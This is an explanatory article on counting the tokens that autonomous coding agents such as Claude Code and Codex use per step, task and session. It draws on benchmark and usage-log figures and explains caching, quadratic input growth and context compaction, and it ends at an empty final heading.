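# How many tokens autonomous AI agents use per task and per hour

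## What is counted when an agent's tokens are counted?

Language models such as Claude and GPT read and write text in tokens. A token is often a whole word or part of one, and a line of program code usually takes several. Before a model processes a text, a tokenizer cuts it into pieces and replaces each piece with a number from a fixed vocabulary. The model generates new numbers one at a time, and software turns them back into text. Providers use tokens to state their prices, their usage limits and the longest text a model can process, so the token has become the usual measure of model use.

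An agent is a language model that uses tools to work through a task. It searches files, runs commands, edits documents, checks the results and continues. The best-documented agents write software, and much of the public data on token use comes from two of them, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. There are several correct ways to count the tokens an agent uses, and they can give very different totals.

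### One small task, step by step

A model only produces text, so a program around it, called the harness, carries out the actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, which Bolin helps build at OpenAI. The harness first assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives in one call. The context starts with standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, notes on permissions and the working folder, and the user's request. The model responds either with a message to the user, which ends the loop, or with a request to run a tool. After a tool request, the harness runs the tool, adds the request and the result to the end of the context, and sends the whole context again.

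Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a program that fails one of its tests. The numbers in this example are invented, and round so they are easy to add.

| Step | New in the context | Input | Re-read | Fresh | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the failing test | Instructions, tool descriptions, the user's request | 12,000 | 0 | 12,000 | 100 |
| 2. Read the file | The command from step 1 and the test report | 13,000 | 12,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
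| 3. Edit the file | The command from step 2 and the text of the file | 16,000 | 13,000 | 3,000 | 400 |
| 4. Run the test | The reasoning and edit from step 3, and a confirmation | 16,500 | 16,000 | 500 | 100 |
| All four steps | | 57,500 | 41,000 | 16,500 | 700 |

By step 4 the model has read its instructions four times, the test report three times and the file twice. (A fifth call would follow, in which the model reads the result of the test and writes its closing message. The example leaves it out.)

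A step is one call to the model together with the tool calls it makes. A task is one piece of work, from the user's instruction to the final answer, and a session is one or more tasks that share a continuing context. These three levels come from *TraceLab*, by Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, a record of how 43 developers used Claude Code and Codex between September 2025 and June 2026. Zhu and colleagues call a task a "request" and Bolin calls it a "turn", but Anthropic's guide to cost tracking uses "turn" for a single step. A figure "per turn" can therefore mean per task or per step, and the two would differ about ninefold in the TraceLab record, where a task took 8.8 steps on average.

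### Four kinds of token, and where the logs put them

Input tokens are everything the model reads at a step, and they are counted again each time it reads them. Some are re-read tokens, which the model already processed at an earlier step. The provider keeps the intermediate results of that processing in a prompt cache, and the model can reuse them. The other input tokens are fresh tokens, which need full processing because they are new or no longer in the cache. Output tokens are what the model writes, including the reasoning tokens it produces while thinking before it acts or answers. Of the 400 output tokens at step 3, perhaps 250 would be reasoning and 150 the edit itself.

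The distinction matters because the kinds of token have very different prices. Compared with an ordinary input token, a re-read token for Claude Opus 5.5 costs a twentieth as much and an output token costs five times as much, according to Anthropic's developer guide *Prompt caching*.

In the table, what the model writes at one step is counted as fresh input at the next. Zhu and colleagues found this in real logs by taking steps with at least 2,000 output tokens and checking whether the re-read part of the next input had grown to include them. It mostly had for GPT-5.4 but mostly had not for Claude models and GPT-5.5, so the provider was processing those models' output a second time. Anthropic also counts earlier reasoning as input when it stays in the context and the model reads it back from the cache, so the same 250 tokens appear once as output and then again as input at each later step.

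Both agents log their usage at every step, but under field names that do not match. Zhu and colleagues had to translate the two formats into one:

| Kind of token | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Re-read | `cache_read_input_tokens` | `cached_input_tokens` |
| Fresh | `input_tokens` plus `cache_creation_input_tokens` | `input_tokens` minus `cached_input_tokens` |
| All input | the three input fields added together | `input_tokens` |
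| Output | `output_tokens` | `output_tokens` |
| Reasoning | inside `output_tokens`, with no field of its own | `reasoning_output_tokens`, already inside `output_tokens` |

The field `input_tokens` covers different things in Codex and Claude Code logs. At step 4 of the example, Codex would log 16,500 tokens there. Claude Code would log almost none, because it would record 16,000 under cache reads and the other 500 under cache creation. Anthropic warns developers that with a 200,000-token document in the cache and a 50-token question, `input_tokens` covers only the question. Treating that field as the whole input would then undercount the input by a factor of about 4,000.

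It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and count tokens twice. OpenAI gives a sample record with 5,000 input tokens, including 1,500 from the cache, and 900 output tokens, including 200 for reasoning. The total is 5,900, but adding all four numbers gives 7,600. For software that uses several providers, Strands Agents' *Usage*, a reference page for a toolkit for building agents, gives a simple test for a single call. If input and output add up to the stated total, the input figure already includes the cached tokens.

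Adding up every entry can also count the same tokens more than once. Anthropic's developer kit can issue several messages for one step, each showing the usage of the whole step. In Anthropic's example, a piece of text and three tool calls each show 100 output tokens, but the step used 100 in total, not 400. Codex writes running totals into its session files, according to *Codex CLI Overview (Beta)*, the manual for ccusage, a tool that adds up usage from such logs. The tool has to subtract each total from the next to find how many tokens were used in between.

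### Three totals for the same run

Even with the fields read correctly, the four-step example has three defensible totals.

The smallest total counts each piece of text once, when it first enters the context. It equals the context at step 4 plus the last command, or 16,600 tokens. If the agent opened the same file twice, both copies would count, since both take up room. This total measures how much material the agent handled and is close to what a "context used" gauge would display.

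Fresh input tokens plus output tokens come to 17,200. The extra 600 are the model's output from the first three steps, which is processed once as output and again as input. This total excludes tokens read from the cache and is the closest to the amount of new computation.

Everything processed, meaning all input plus all output, comes to 58,200.

Two of these totals depend only on what the agent did, but fresh plus output also depends on how long the agent waits between steps. Anthropic's cache lasts five minutes by default. If the agent stops before step 4 to ask for permission and the user takes longer than that to answer, all 16,500 tokens of context at step 4 have to be processed as fresh input. Fresh plus output then rises from 17,200 to 33,200 tokens, although the agent has read and written the same text.

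In the example, the largest total is only three and a half times the smallest because the run is short. Over forty steps, with the context still growing by 1,500 tokens a step, the distinct text would be about 71,000 tokens and the total processed would be about 1.66 million, 23 times as much.

Real use shows a wider spread still. The developers in the TraceLab record ran 4,265 sessions with 357,161 steps, and Zhu and colleagues published enough detail to work out all three totals:

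| Total | Four-step example | Example with a long pause | TraceLab record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct text | 16,600 | 16,600 | 0.6–0.7 billion |
| Fresh plus output | 17,200 | 33,200 | 2.5 billion |
| Everything processed | 58,200 | 58,200 | 55.1 billion |

The first figure in the last column is the least certain. Zhu and colleagues estimated the new material from users and tools by measuring how much the context grew at each step and subtracting what the model had written. That gave 430 million tokens, to which the 187 million output tokens must be added back. The figure is a range because their calculation covers about 70 million fewer fresh tokens than the full record. Their introduction gives the ratio of fresh tokens to truly new ones as 3.8, but their detailed results give 5.3, which matches the underlying counts. The total number of tokens processed is 80 to 90 times the distinct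 text and about 22 times the fresh and output tokens combined.

A sample log line in OpenAI's Codex documentation shows how much the counts can differ for one small job, in which the agent lists what is in a folder. The line records 24,763 input tokens, 24,448 of them from the cache, and 122 output tokens. The total is 24,885 tokens with cached input and 437 without it. With so few fresh input tokens, the cache must already have held Codex's standing instructions before the job began, so 437 is probably lower than the total would be if each distinct piece of text were counted once.

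Published figures use different counting methods. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran agents on 500 software repairs and counted the whole history again at every step, which gives the largest of the three totals. They report millions of tokens per repair. A developer who watched the context gauge during such a run might correctly report a tenth of that or less, because the gauge shows only the tokens in context at that moment.

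### Tokens of different models

Each family of models has its own tokenizer, and different tokenizers can split the same text into different numbers of tokens. Providers also sometimes change the tokenizer within a family. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said the same input could take 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as before, depending on the kind of content. As far as Willison (2026) could tell in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, which describes a tool for comparing the old and new counts, this was the first such change in a Claude model. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* says that the same text takes about 30 percent more tokens on that later model than on Sonnet 4.6. The increase can be larger for images, which matters for agents that work from screenshots. A 2,000 by 1,500 pixel image takes about two and a half times as many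 tokens on the newer model because it processes images at a higher resolution.

A 30 percent increase would turn the example's 58,200 tokens into about 75,700 with no change in what the agent did. The effect on users' costs is less certain. In *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*, Summerville looked at customers of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, and found that costs rose by 12 to 27 percent for those who moved from Opus 4.6 to 4.7, except on short prompts. The data are OpenRouter's own, and they measure bills, which also depend on caching and on how much the model writes.

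The 55.1 billion tokens in the TraceLab record are thus a mix of different units, since they come from 23 models from two companies, including both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A 30 percent discrepancy is small compared with the effect of choosing one total over another, but it can easily reverse the ranking of two models with similar counts.

### Reading a published figure

- Are cache reads included? If the source does not say, the ratio of input to output is a good clue. In the TraceLab record it was about 294 to 1 with cache reads and 12.5 to 1 without them.
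- Are reasoning tokens included? The `output_tokens` field of both Claude Code and Codex contains them. A count made from the text a user can see does not.
- Are subagents and failed runs included? A subagent is an agent that another agent starts, with a context of its own, so a count of the main agent's steps misses it. As for failures, Bai and colleagues averaged over all four attempts at each repair, successful or not. If half of all attempts fail, the tokens spent per solved task are double the tokens per attempt.
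- Is it a mean or a median? A Claude step in the TraceLab record took in 8,479 fresh tokens on average but only 857 at the median, because a small number of steps had to load a very long context from scratch.

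## How many tokens does one task take?

An agent usually processes between a few hundred thousand and a few million tokens on a programming task, and about 99 percent or more of them are input. Smaller tasks, such as answering a question with a search tool, take tens of thousands. These totals, and the figures below unless otherwise noted, count the context again each time the model reads it.

The figures come from benchmarks and from logs of real use. In a benchmark, many models attempt the same problems, so their totals are easy to compare. Logs cover whatever people asked for, often in the middle of a session that already holds a lot of text. In both, the average coding task uses between roughly 250,000 and two million tokens, but benchmark runs take more steps and have much shorter contexts than real tasks.

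### Software repairs in a benchmark

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problem reports from GitHub, each with the project's code and tests for checking a repair. Bai and colleagues had eight models attempt every problem four times without human help, for a total of 16,000 runs. All the runs used OpenHands, an open-source harness. The models, all from 2025, were Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, and two models with public weights from Chinese companies, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-Coder.

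Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each used, on average, over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5. Bai and colleagues plot each model's average without printing the values, but given that gap, Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 must each have averaged more than 1.5 million tokens per repair. When the models had to estimate their own use, they received a worked example that assigns 1.25 million input tokens and 18,500 output tokens to a bug that affects many files, but a person wrote the example, so these figures are not measurements.

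Using more tokens did not reliably lead to better results. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 combined low token use with high accuracy, while Kimi-K2 used the most tokens and solved the fewest problems.

Bai and colleagues compared token use on the 230 problems that all eight models solved and the 100 that none solved, to check whether the models that used the most tokens had simply put more work into the hard problems. The models ranked in much the same order on both sets, but the gap between them was wider on the unsolved problems. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 used less than half a million more tokens on the unsolved problems than on the solved ones, while Kimi-K2 used about 2 million more. The models that used fewer tokens also opened and edited fewer files. For Kimi-K2, Qwen3-Coder and Claude Sonnet 4, around half of these actions were repeats on a file the agent had already viewed or changed.

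The choice of problem mattered even more than the choice of model. The most expensive problem took about 7 million more tokens than the cheapest. Each problem's figure is an average over 32 runs, four by each model, so a single run that went astray cannot explain the difference. (When one model repeated one problem, its most expensive run took about twice as many tokens as its cheapest.)

Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *TokenCast*, later found much lower totals on the same benchmark. They recorded 11,712 agent runs to train and test their method for forecasting token use. They used 144 of the 500 problems, from twelve software projects, and ran six models in two harnesses, OpenHands and DeepSeek Harness. The table gives the median run.

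| Model | Tokens, DeepSeek Harness | Solved | Tokens, OpenHands | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 245,400 | 40.7% | 314,500 | 36.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 258,100 | 41.7% | 470,700 | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 333,500 | 43.5% | 253,500 | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 280,900 | 34.3% | 336,800 | 33.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 526,000 | 29.6% | 211,500 | 31.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 508,800 | 9.5% | 619,700 | 11.8% |

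Qwen3.8-27B used the most tokens of the six models in one harness and the fewest in the other, with nearly the same success rate. This complicates Bai and colleagues' conclusion that token efficiency is an inherent characteristic of the model. Their ranking held across easy and hard problems, but they tested every model in a single harness. Besides the harness software, Ouyang and colleagues' two setups differed in operating environment (Windows in one, Linux containers in the other) and in the agents' tools. Even so, a figure for tokens per repair with a given model is of little use without the name of the harness.

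Part of the gap between the two studies comes from comparing a median with a mean. A minority of long runs raised GPT-5.4's mean to 475,600 tokens, between one and a half and two times its medians. In one set of 288 GPT-5.4 runs, 30 percent finished within 174,000 tokens and 60 percent within 277,000. Ouyang and colleagues also used newer models, set the three from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to their lowest reasoning level, and chose a different mix of problems. Any of these differences could explain the rest of the gap, but their effects can't be separated using the published figures.

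With only about 38 percent of its runs correct, GPT-5.4 used roughly 1.2 million tokens for every problem it solved.

Command-line tasks use a similar number of tokens. *Terminal-Bench* (2026) describes a benchmark of 89 such tasks, modelled on real work, each with its own environment and tests. Vals AI's June results page, *Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), ranked GPT-5.5 first with a score of 73.2 percent. The model used about 241,800 tokens per test in the Terminus 2 harness, which works out to about 330,000 per success.

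Vals AI's figure of 241,800 tokens per test appears to cover all tokens processed, including those re-read from the cache, like the figures of Bai and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues. Each test cost $0.76. At GPT-5.5's list price of $5 per million fresh input tokens, 241,800 tokens would have cost $1.21, and more if some of them were output. At list prices, the bill could be as low as $0.76 only if at least two fifths of the tokens were cheaper re-reads from the cache.

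### Everyday work with coding agents

For real use, the main source is the TraceLab record of 43 developers. Zhu and colleagues logged 54.9 billion input tokens and 186.9 million output tokens in it. Dividing these by the number of steps, tasks and sessions gives the averages:

| Unit | Number in the record | Mean input | Mean output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 357,161 | 154,000 | 520 |
| Task | about 39,000 | 1.4 million | 4,800 |
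| Session | 4,265 | 12.9 million | 44,000 |

The number of tasks follows from the average of 9.2 per session.

The average Codex session used 16.6 million input tokens, compared with 10.6 million for Claude Code, because it ran for 136 steps rather than 52. Each Claude Code step took in more, 203,000 tokens on average compared with 122,000 for Codex, partly because the Claude models could hold a longer context. The largest Claude contexts approached a million tokens, while those in Codex levelled off at around 230,000. The ratio of input to output was almost the same in both.

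The average task in this record used about three times as many tokens as a GPT-5.4 benchmark repair, in fewer than half as many steps. A typical GPT-5.4 repair took 20 or 21 steps, and Ouyang and colleagues measured an average of 19,600 tokens per step. The developers' agents took about nine steps per task and used 154,000 tokens per step.

Much of that difference comes from how much context the agent starts with. A benchmark run begins with an empty session, while a developer's fifth request of the afternoon begins with everything the agent read and wrote during the first four, all of which it rereads at each step. Zhu and colleagues give this as a reason not to use benchmarks as a stand-in for real work, because a benchmark problem corresponds to a single request within a larger project and replaying it underestimates how much the context grows. The same small repair could take 400,000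 tokens in a new session and well over a million in an old one.

Sources also differ on where one task ends and the next begins. Zhu and colleagues start a new task with each user message that sets the agent to work. Arena's *agent categories and cost*, which describes how the company's leaderboard measures agents, groups messages with the same purpose into one task. In its example, a user takes four turns with the agent to get a piece of sheet music rearranged for the violin. Arena counts this as one task, while Zhu and colleagues would count four. Under Arena's definition, the TraceLab average would be higher than 1.4 million tokens.

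### The average task and the typical one

Few of the developers' sessions came anywhere near 12.9 million tokens. Zhu and colleagues report the spread in dollars at list prices, and their figures show how lopsided it is:

| Unit | Mean cost | Median cost | Mean divided by median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step | $0.11 | $0.07 | 1.6 |
| Task | $1.01 | $0.33 | 3 |
| Session | $9.70 | $0.61 | 16 |

Token use is fairly similar from step to step. It differs more between tasks because the number of steps varies. At least a quarter of tasks needed no tool results, the median task had one step that followed a tool result, and one in ten had 20 or more such steps. Token use differs most between sessions. At least half of sessions consisted of a single task, but the longest one percent had 137 or more, and each task in a long session uses many tokens because the context is already large.

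Spending was uneven across sessions. The cheaper half of the sessions cost at most 61 cents each, and together at most about 3 percent of the $40,431 total. The most expensive 1 percent, about 43 sessions, cost at least $178 each, and together at least 18 percent of the total.

Re-read tokens accounted for 59.5 percent of the bill, which works out to about 46 cents per million. At that rate, the median task's 16 cents' worth of re-read tokens comes to about 350,000 tokens, and the median session's 17 cents' worth comes to about 370,000. Fresh input adds perhaps 10,000 tokens to the task and 50,000 to the session. These estimates are rough because the price of a million re-read tokens ranged from 10 to 50 cents depending on the model, but they still put the typical task at about a quarter of the mean and the typical session at about a thirtieth.

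For a developer estimating how many tokens the next request will use, 350,000 is therefore a better first guess than 1.4 million. A company budgeting for a whole department needs the mean, because its total includes the rare enormous sessions.

The pattern has held as the project has collected more data. Its website now covers 665,453 steps, and SyFI TraceLab's *What does a coding session / request / step cost* gives a mean of $11.80 per session, about 15 times the median of $0.79. The median cost per task rose only from 33 to 34 cents.

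The sample is narrow, however. The trace comes from Zhu and colleagues' own daily use of coding agents for research in which they build, evaluate and analyse computer systems. The team is based at the University of Washington, Wuhan University of Technology and Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Of the 43 developers, 37 used Claude Code and 22 used Codex, including 16 who used both. Zhu and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to other organisations or ways of working. Someone who maintains a company website, for example, may set shorter tasks on smaller files. With so few people, a handful of heavy users could also shift every mean. They would affect the medians less, but the medians still reflect the habits of researchers who know these tools well.

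### Questions, documents and data

Outside programming, the totals depend on how many steps an agent takes and how much text it carries through them. Ouyang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on three other benchmarks with the same two harnesses, which makes the comparison unusually direct:

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Median steps | Mean tokens per step | Mean tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
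| MMLU-Pro | Answers an exam question | 4–6 | 8,200 | 50,600 |
| Search-R1 | Answers a factual question by searching | 8 | 6,000 | 53,500 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs software | 20–21 | 19,600 | 475,600 |
| LongBench-v2 | Answers a question about a long text | 5–6 | 135,700 | 771,200 |

The two largest totals have different causes. A software repair uses many tokens because it takes many steps with a growing context. A LongBench-v2 question takes only five or six steps, but it comes with a long document that the agent can re-read at every step, even when it is only saving its answer to a file. On this benchmark, the six models' medians ranged from about 360,000 tokens to just over a million.

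On MMLU-Pro, where the agent only has to answer a multiple-choice question and write the answer to a file, it still used an average of 50,600 tokens per task, because each step carried about 8,200. Most of those 8,200 were probably the harness's instructions and tool descriptions, since the context held little else. Token use again depended on the harness, with GPT-5.4 using a median of 21,600 tokens in DeepSeek Harness and 46,100 in OpenHands. It answered 81.9 percent of the questions correctly in both.

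Search-R1 is the closest of the four to web research. The agent answers questions by searching a stored collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages. Half of the questions need one fact, and half need several facts put together. The six models' medians ranged from 37,500 to 136,400 tokens per task. These figures probably underestimate the tokens needed for research on the open web, because each search returned only three passages, and an agent that opened whole web pages would add far more text to its context with every search.

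Agents that analyze data can read far fewer tokens for each one they write than agents in long coding sessions do. *GABench* (2026) tests agents on graphs (networks of linked items) and adds up the tokens from all the calls in a run. DeepSeek-V4-Pro used about 56,800 input tokens and 7,050 output tokens per machine-learning task, a ratio of 8 to 1. On open-ended questions about graphs, it used between 39,000 and 88,000 input tokens and between 10,000 and 18,000 output tokens, a ratio of between 3 to 1 and 5 to 1. The ratio of nearly 300 to 1 in the TraceLab record comes from long coding sessions, so applying it to agents in general would badly underestimate how much some of them write.

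In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, the widest range of tasks in one study. The benchmarks cover web navigation, programming, scientific research and customer service, such as handling airline passengers' requests. The model calls in the 21,730 runs totaled 2.5 billion tokens and cost about $40,000, an average of about 115,000 tokens and $1.84 per run.

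That average is probably too low to compare with the others. Dividing the $40,000 cost by the 2.5 billion tokens gives $16 per million tokens. Claude Opus 4.1, an especially expensive model in the study, cost $15 per million input tokens. Most of the other models were far cheaper, and most of the tokens agents use are input. Either the 2.5 billion leaves out much of the text that agents re-read, or the $40,000 also covered other expenses, such as renting the hundreds of machines the agents ran on. Kapoor and colleagues write that agents often use hundreds of thousands of tokens per run, which fits the first explanation better.

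### The figures side by side

Output counts can also be inexact. *NatureBench* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can match results published in the Nature family of journals, uses exact output figures for Claude Opus, GPT and Gemini models. The logged figures are incomplete for other companies' models running in Claude Code, so the paper estimates one token for every four characters the agent wrote. This estimate would leave out any reasoning that isn't in the transcript.

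All figures in the table below are means per task or run. Where a source gives a single combined total for input and output tokens, that total is listed in the input column.

| Type of task | Model | Harness | Input | Output | Counting method and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair, 500 problems | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi-K2 | OpenHands | over 1.5 million | in the total | Everything processed; minimum derived from the gap to GPT-5; Bai and colleagues |
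| Software repair, 144 problems | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek Harness, OpenHands | about 471,000 | about 5,000 | Everything processed; split based on a 99 percent input share; Ouyang and colleagues |
| Command-line jobs | GPT-5.5 | Terminus 2 | 241,800 | in the total | Includes re-read tokens, judging by the price; Vals AI |
| Everyday coding | 23 models | Claude Code, Codex | 1.4 million | 4,800 | Everything processed; the typical task is nearer 350,000; Zhu and colleagues |
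| Factual questions with search | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek Harness, OpenHands | 53,500 | in the total | Everything processed; Ouyang and colleagues |
| Exam questions | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek Harness, OpenHands | 50,600 | in the total | Everything processed; Ouyang and colleagues |
| Questions about long texts | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek Harness, OpenHands | 771,200 | in the total | Everything processed; Ouyang and colleagues |
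| Machine learning on graphs | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GABench test setup | 56,800 | 7,050 | Sum over all calls; *GABench* |
| Nine mixed benchmarks | 9 models | Several | 115,000 | in the total | Probably omits much re-read text; Kapoor and colleagues |

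## Why does an agent use so many more tokens than a chat?

An agent calls the model far more often than a person in a chat does, and the model rereads the whole context on every call. Each step also adds text to that context, so an agent that runs for twice as many steps adds about twice as much text, but the model may read almost four times as much in total. This helps explain why published comparisons find that agents use anywhere from 4 to 1,200 times as many tokens as chats.

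### How the input adds up

Suppose an agent starts with a context of L tokens and every step adds g tokens. The model reads L tokens at the first step, L + g at the second, L + 2g at the third, and L + (K − 1)g at the last of K steps. Because the growth is steady, the average step is halfway between the first and the last, at L + g(K − 1)/2. Multiplying this average by the number of steps gives the total:

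total input = K·L + g·K(K − 1)/2

The first term is the starting context, which the model reads K times. The second is everything the agent has added since, and it grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

The TraceLab record provides a realistic value for g. Zhu and colleagues found that the context grew at more than 96 percent of steps, by an average of 1,719 tokens in Claude Code and 1,838 in Codex. The model's own output made up about two fifths of this growth in Claude Code and a quarter in Codex, and most of the rest came from tools. The table uses a growth of 1,800 tokens per step and a starting context of 20,000, a round figure for the instructions, tool descriptions and first request.

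| Steps | Context at the last step | Total input | Share due to growth | Average times the model reads each token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36,200 | 281,000 | 29% | 8 |
| 25 | 63,200 | 1.0 million | 52% | 16 |
| 50 | 108,200 | 3.2 million | 69% | 30 |
| 100 | 198,200 | 10.9 million | 82% | 55 |
| 200 | 378,200 | 39.8 million | 90% | 105 |

In the 50-step run, the model reads 3.2 million tokens, although the context never holds more than 108,200. It reads each token about 30 times on average, from 50 times for the 20,000 starting tokens to once for the last tool result. At TraceLab's average of 520 output tokens per step, the model would write 26,000 tokens in the whole run.

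A coding agent's total input grows quadratically with the number of steps. Bai and colleagues attribute these agents' high token use to "exponential growth" of input, but exponential growth would produce much larger totals in long runs. Going from 50 to 100 steps multiplies the total by 3.4. If every additional 50 steps did the same, 150 steps would take 37 million tokens and 200 steps would take 126 million. The formula gives 23 million and 40 million.

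The formula fits the benchmark results reasonably well. Bai and colleagues trace one repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5 that took 31 steps. The formula gives 1.46 million tokens read for a run of that length, using the same starting context and growth as in the table. This is close to what their results imply for the model, an average of at least 1.5 million per repair, even though the growth figure comes from other agents doing other work.

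For everyday tasks in the middle of a session, the starting context matters more than its growth during the task. In a task of nine steps, about the average in the TraceLab record, an agent that starts with a context of 20,000 tokens reads 245,000 tokens in total. If it starts with 150,000, it reads 1.41 million, almost exactly the mean per task in Zhu and colleagues' data. In both cases, growth during the task accounts for only 65,000 of the tokens read.

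An agent's total token use depends on how many calls it makes as well as how large its context grows. The company exe.dev, which makes the coding agent Shelley, found that conversations that reached 100,000 tokens had taken very different numbers of calls to get there. It concludes that the amount of re-reading depends on the number of tokens times the number of calls, rather than the number of tokens squared. This is consistent with the formula, whose second term is quadratic only if the growth per step stays the same. An agent whose context grows steadily from 20,000 to 100,000 tokens reads 1.2 million tokens if it gets there in 20 calls and 6 million if it takes 100.

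This has a practical consequence for how agents read files. Some harnesses, including Shelley's, refuse to pass on a tool result above a certain size, so the agent has to read a long file in pieces. exe.dev considers this a mistake, because the agent will read the whole file anyway and may as well do so in one call instead of five. Suppose the context holds 50,000 tokens and the file has 10,000. If the agent opens the whole file at once, the next call reads 60,000 tokens. If it opens the file in five pieces of 2,000 tokens, the five calls that receive them read 280,000 tokens between them and end up with the same context. (If the agent finds what it needs in the first piece, of course, the limit saves tokens.)

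### Why text that enters early costs more

Real contexts do not grow by the same amount at every step. A command that checks whether a file exists adds very little, while opening a long file can add tens of thousands of tokens at once. For uneven growth, Ouyang and colleagues give an exact rule for joining two stretches of a run, which they use in TokenCast, their method for forecasting token use. They describe each stretch with three numbers:

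- n is the number of calls.
- g is the net change in the length of the context over the stretch.
- b is the number of tokens the stretch uses beyond n times its starting context.

When stretch B follows stretch A, the calls add up and so do the changes in context. The third number needs an extra term:

b (both stretches) = b (A) + b (B) + n_B·g_A

Stretch A has added g_A tokens to the context, and each of the n_B calls in stretch B reads them again. The extra term counts these repeated reads. The rule follows from the definitions alone, so it holds however the context grows.

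This is easiest to see by splitting the 50-step run into two halves of 25 steps and counting only input. In the first half, the agent reads the 20,000 starting tokens 25 times, which comes to 500,000, and uses another 540,000 rereading text added during that half, for a total of 1.04 million. The second half adds the same amount of new text, but the agent must also reread the 45,000 tokens from the first half 25 times. That adds 1,125,000 tokens and brings the second half to 2.17 million. The two halves together come to 3,205,000, the same total as before. If the agent could do the second half in a new session that also started at 20,000 tokens, it would need only 1.04 million there too.

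The rule also explains why a large file adds more input tokens when the agent opens it early. Suppose the agent in the 50-step run opens a 30,000-token file at step 5. The text enters the context at step 6, and the model reads it at each of the 45 remaining steps. This adds 1.35 million tokens, or 42 percent, to the run's input. If the agent opens the same file at step 45, the model reads it five times, which adds 150,000 tokens, or 5 percent.

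Coding agents tend to read early because they have to find the cause of a problem before they can fix it. Bai and colleagues divided Claude Sonnet 4.5's repairs into five phases. Setup took 10 percent of the steps, exploring the code took 30 percent, and fixing the problem, checking the fix and finishing up took the other 60 percent. In a 50-step repair with those proportions, the model would read a file opened midway through exploration about 37 times, even if the file turned out to be irrelevant, unless the harness removed it.

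The same rule applies to what the model writes as to what it reads, except for some reasoning tokens. Providers charge for reasoning tokens when the model produces them, but some setups then drop them from the context. Ouyang and colleagues count such tokens in b and not in g, so they add nothing to the input of later stretches. If 1,000 reasoning tokens instead stay in the context for another 40 steps, they add 40,000 tokens of input.

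### What happens when the context fills up

The quadratic growth cannot continue indefinitely, because every model has a maximum context length. When an agent approaches that limit, the harness can use compaction, which replaces most of the context with a short summary so the agent can continue. In Ouyang and colleagues' terms, this is a stretch with a negative g. If the context drops from 200,000 to 20,000 tokens, every later call processes 180,000 fewer tokens than it would have without compaction.

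Over a long run, the context then rises and falls between a floor and a ceiling. If the floor is 20,000 tokens, the ceiling is 200,000 and each step adds 1,800, each climb takes 100 steps. The average context is halfway between the two, at 110,000 tokens, so the model reads about 11 million tokens per climb. Each further climb adds the same amount, so input now grows in proportion to the number of steps. Over 1,000 steps, the model would read about 110 million tokens. Without compaction, it would read 919 million, assuming it could hold the 1.8 million tokens of context that would build up.

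In the TraceLab record, Codex read an average of about 122,000 tokens per step, close to the 110,000 in this example. This match alone is weak evidence, because the estimate depends on the chosen floor and ceiling. The spread of context sizes is a better test. If a context grows steadily, drops and grows again, it should be at each size between the floor and ceiling about equally often. The table compares such an even spread with the re-read tokens that Zhu and colleagues measured at each step. The ceiling is set at 231,000 tokens because 99 percent of Codex steps were at or below that size.

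| Share of steps with less re-read context | Even spread from 20,000 to 231,000 | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 73,000 | 67,000 | 60,000 |
| 50% | 126,000 | 116,000 | 126,000 |
| 90% | 210,000 | 202,000 | 467,000 |

Codex comes close to the even spread, but Claude Code does not. Half of its steps re-read fewer than 126,000 tokens of context, but one in ten re-read more than 467,000. The Claude models could hold more context, so a long Claude Code session could grow well past the point where Codex had to summarize. A longer context limit therefore means fewer compactions but more input per step.

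Zhu and colleagues had to infer compactions from the token counts. They counted a step as a compaction if the input started at 75 percent or more of the session's peak, fell by at least 64,000 tokens, and stayed below 75 percent of its previous level for the next three steps. Of 1,630 drops of at least 64,000 tokens, 1,519 met the other two conditions. The count leaves out compactions of shorter contexts, because a drop from 70,000 to 15,000 tokens, for example, is too small to qualify.

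| | Claude Code | Codex | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions with at least one compaction | 4.5% | 18.4% | 9.7% |
| Average number in those sessions | 2.4 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Share in the middle of a task | 63% | 91.9% | 86.5% |

Fewer than one session in ten had a compaction, but those sessions were long and contained a large part of the work. If each of the 1,235 compactions in Codex followed a climb of 100 steps, the climbs would account for about 57 percent of all Codex steps. This estimate is rough because the climbs could have been shorter, but it shows how compaction can affect Codex's average even though four out of five sessions never reach it.

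Most compactions happened in the middle of a task, while the agent was working through tool results and the user may not have been watching. In a long unattended run, the quadratic formula applies only while the context grows toward the first compaction. After that, the average context per step is the useful number for estimating total tokens.

Codex contexts also shrank by smaller amounts. The context was shorter than at the previous step in 31 percent of the steps that began with a user's message, compared with 1.7 percent in Claude Code. Nearly all of these reductions were below 64,000 tokens, and many were below 1,000, so they lower the total much less than a compaction does.

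### Comparing an agent with a chat

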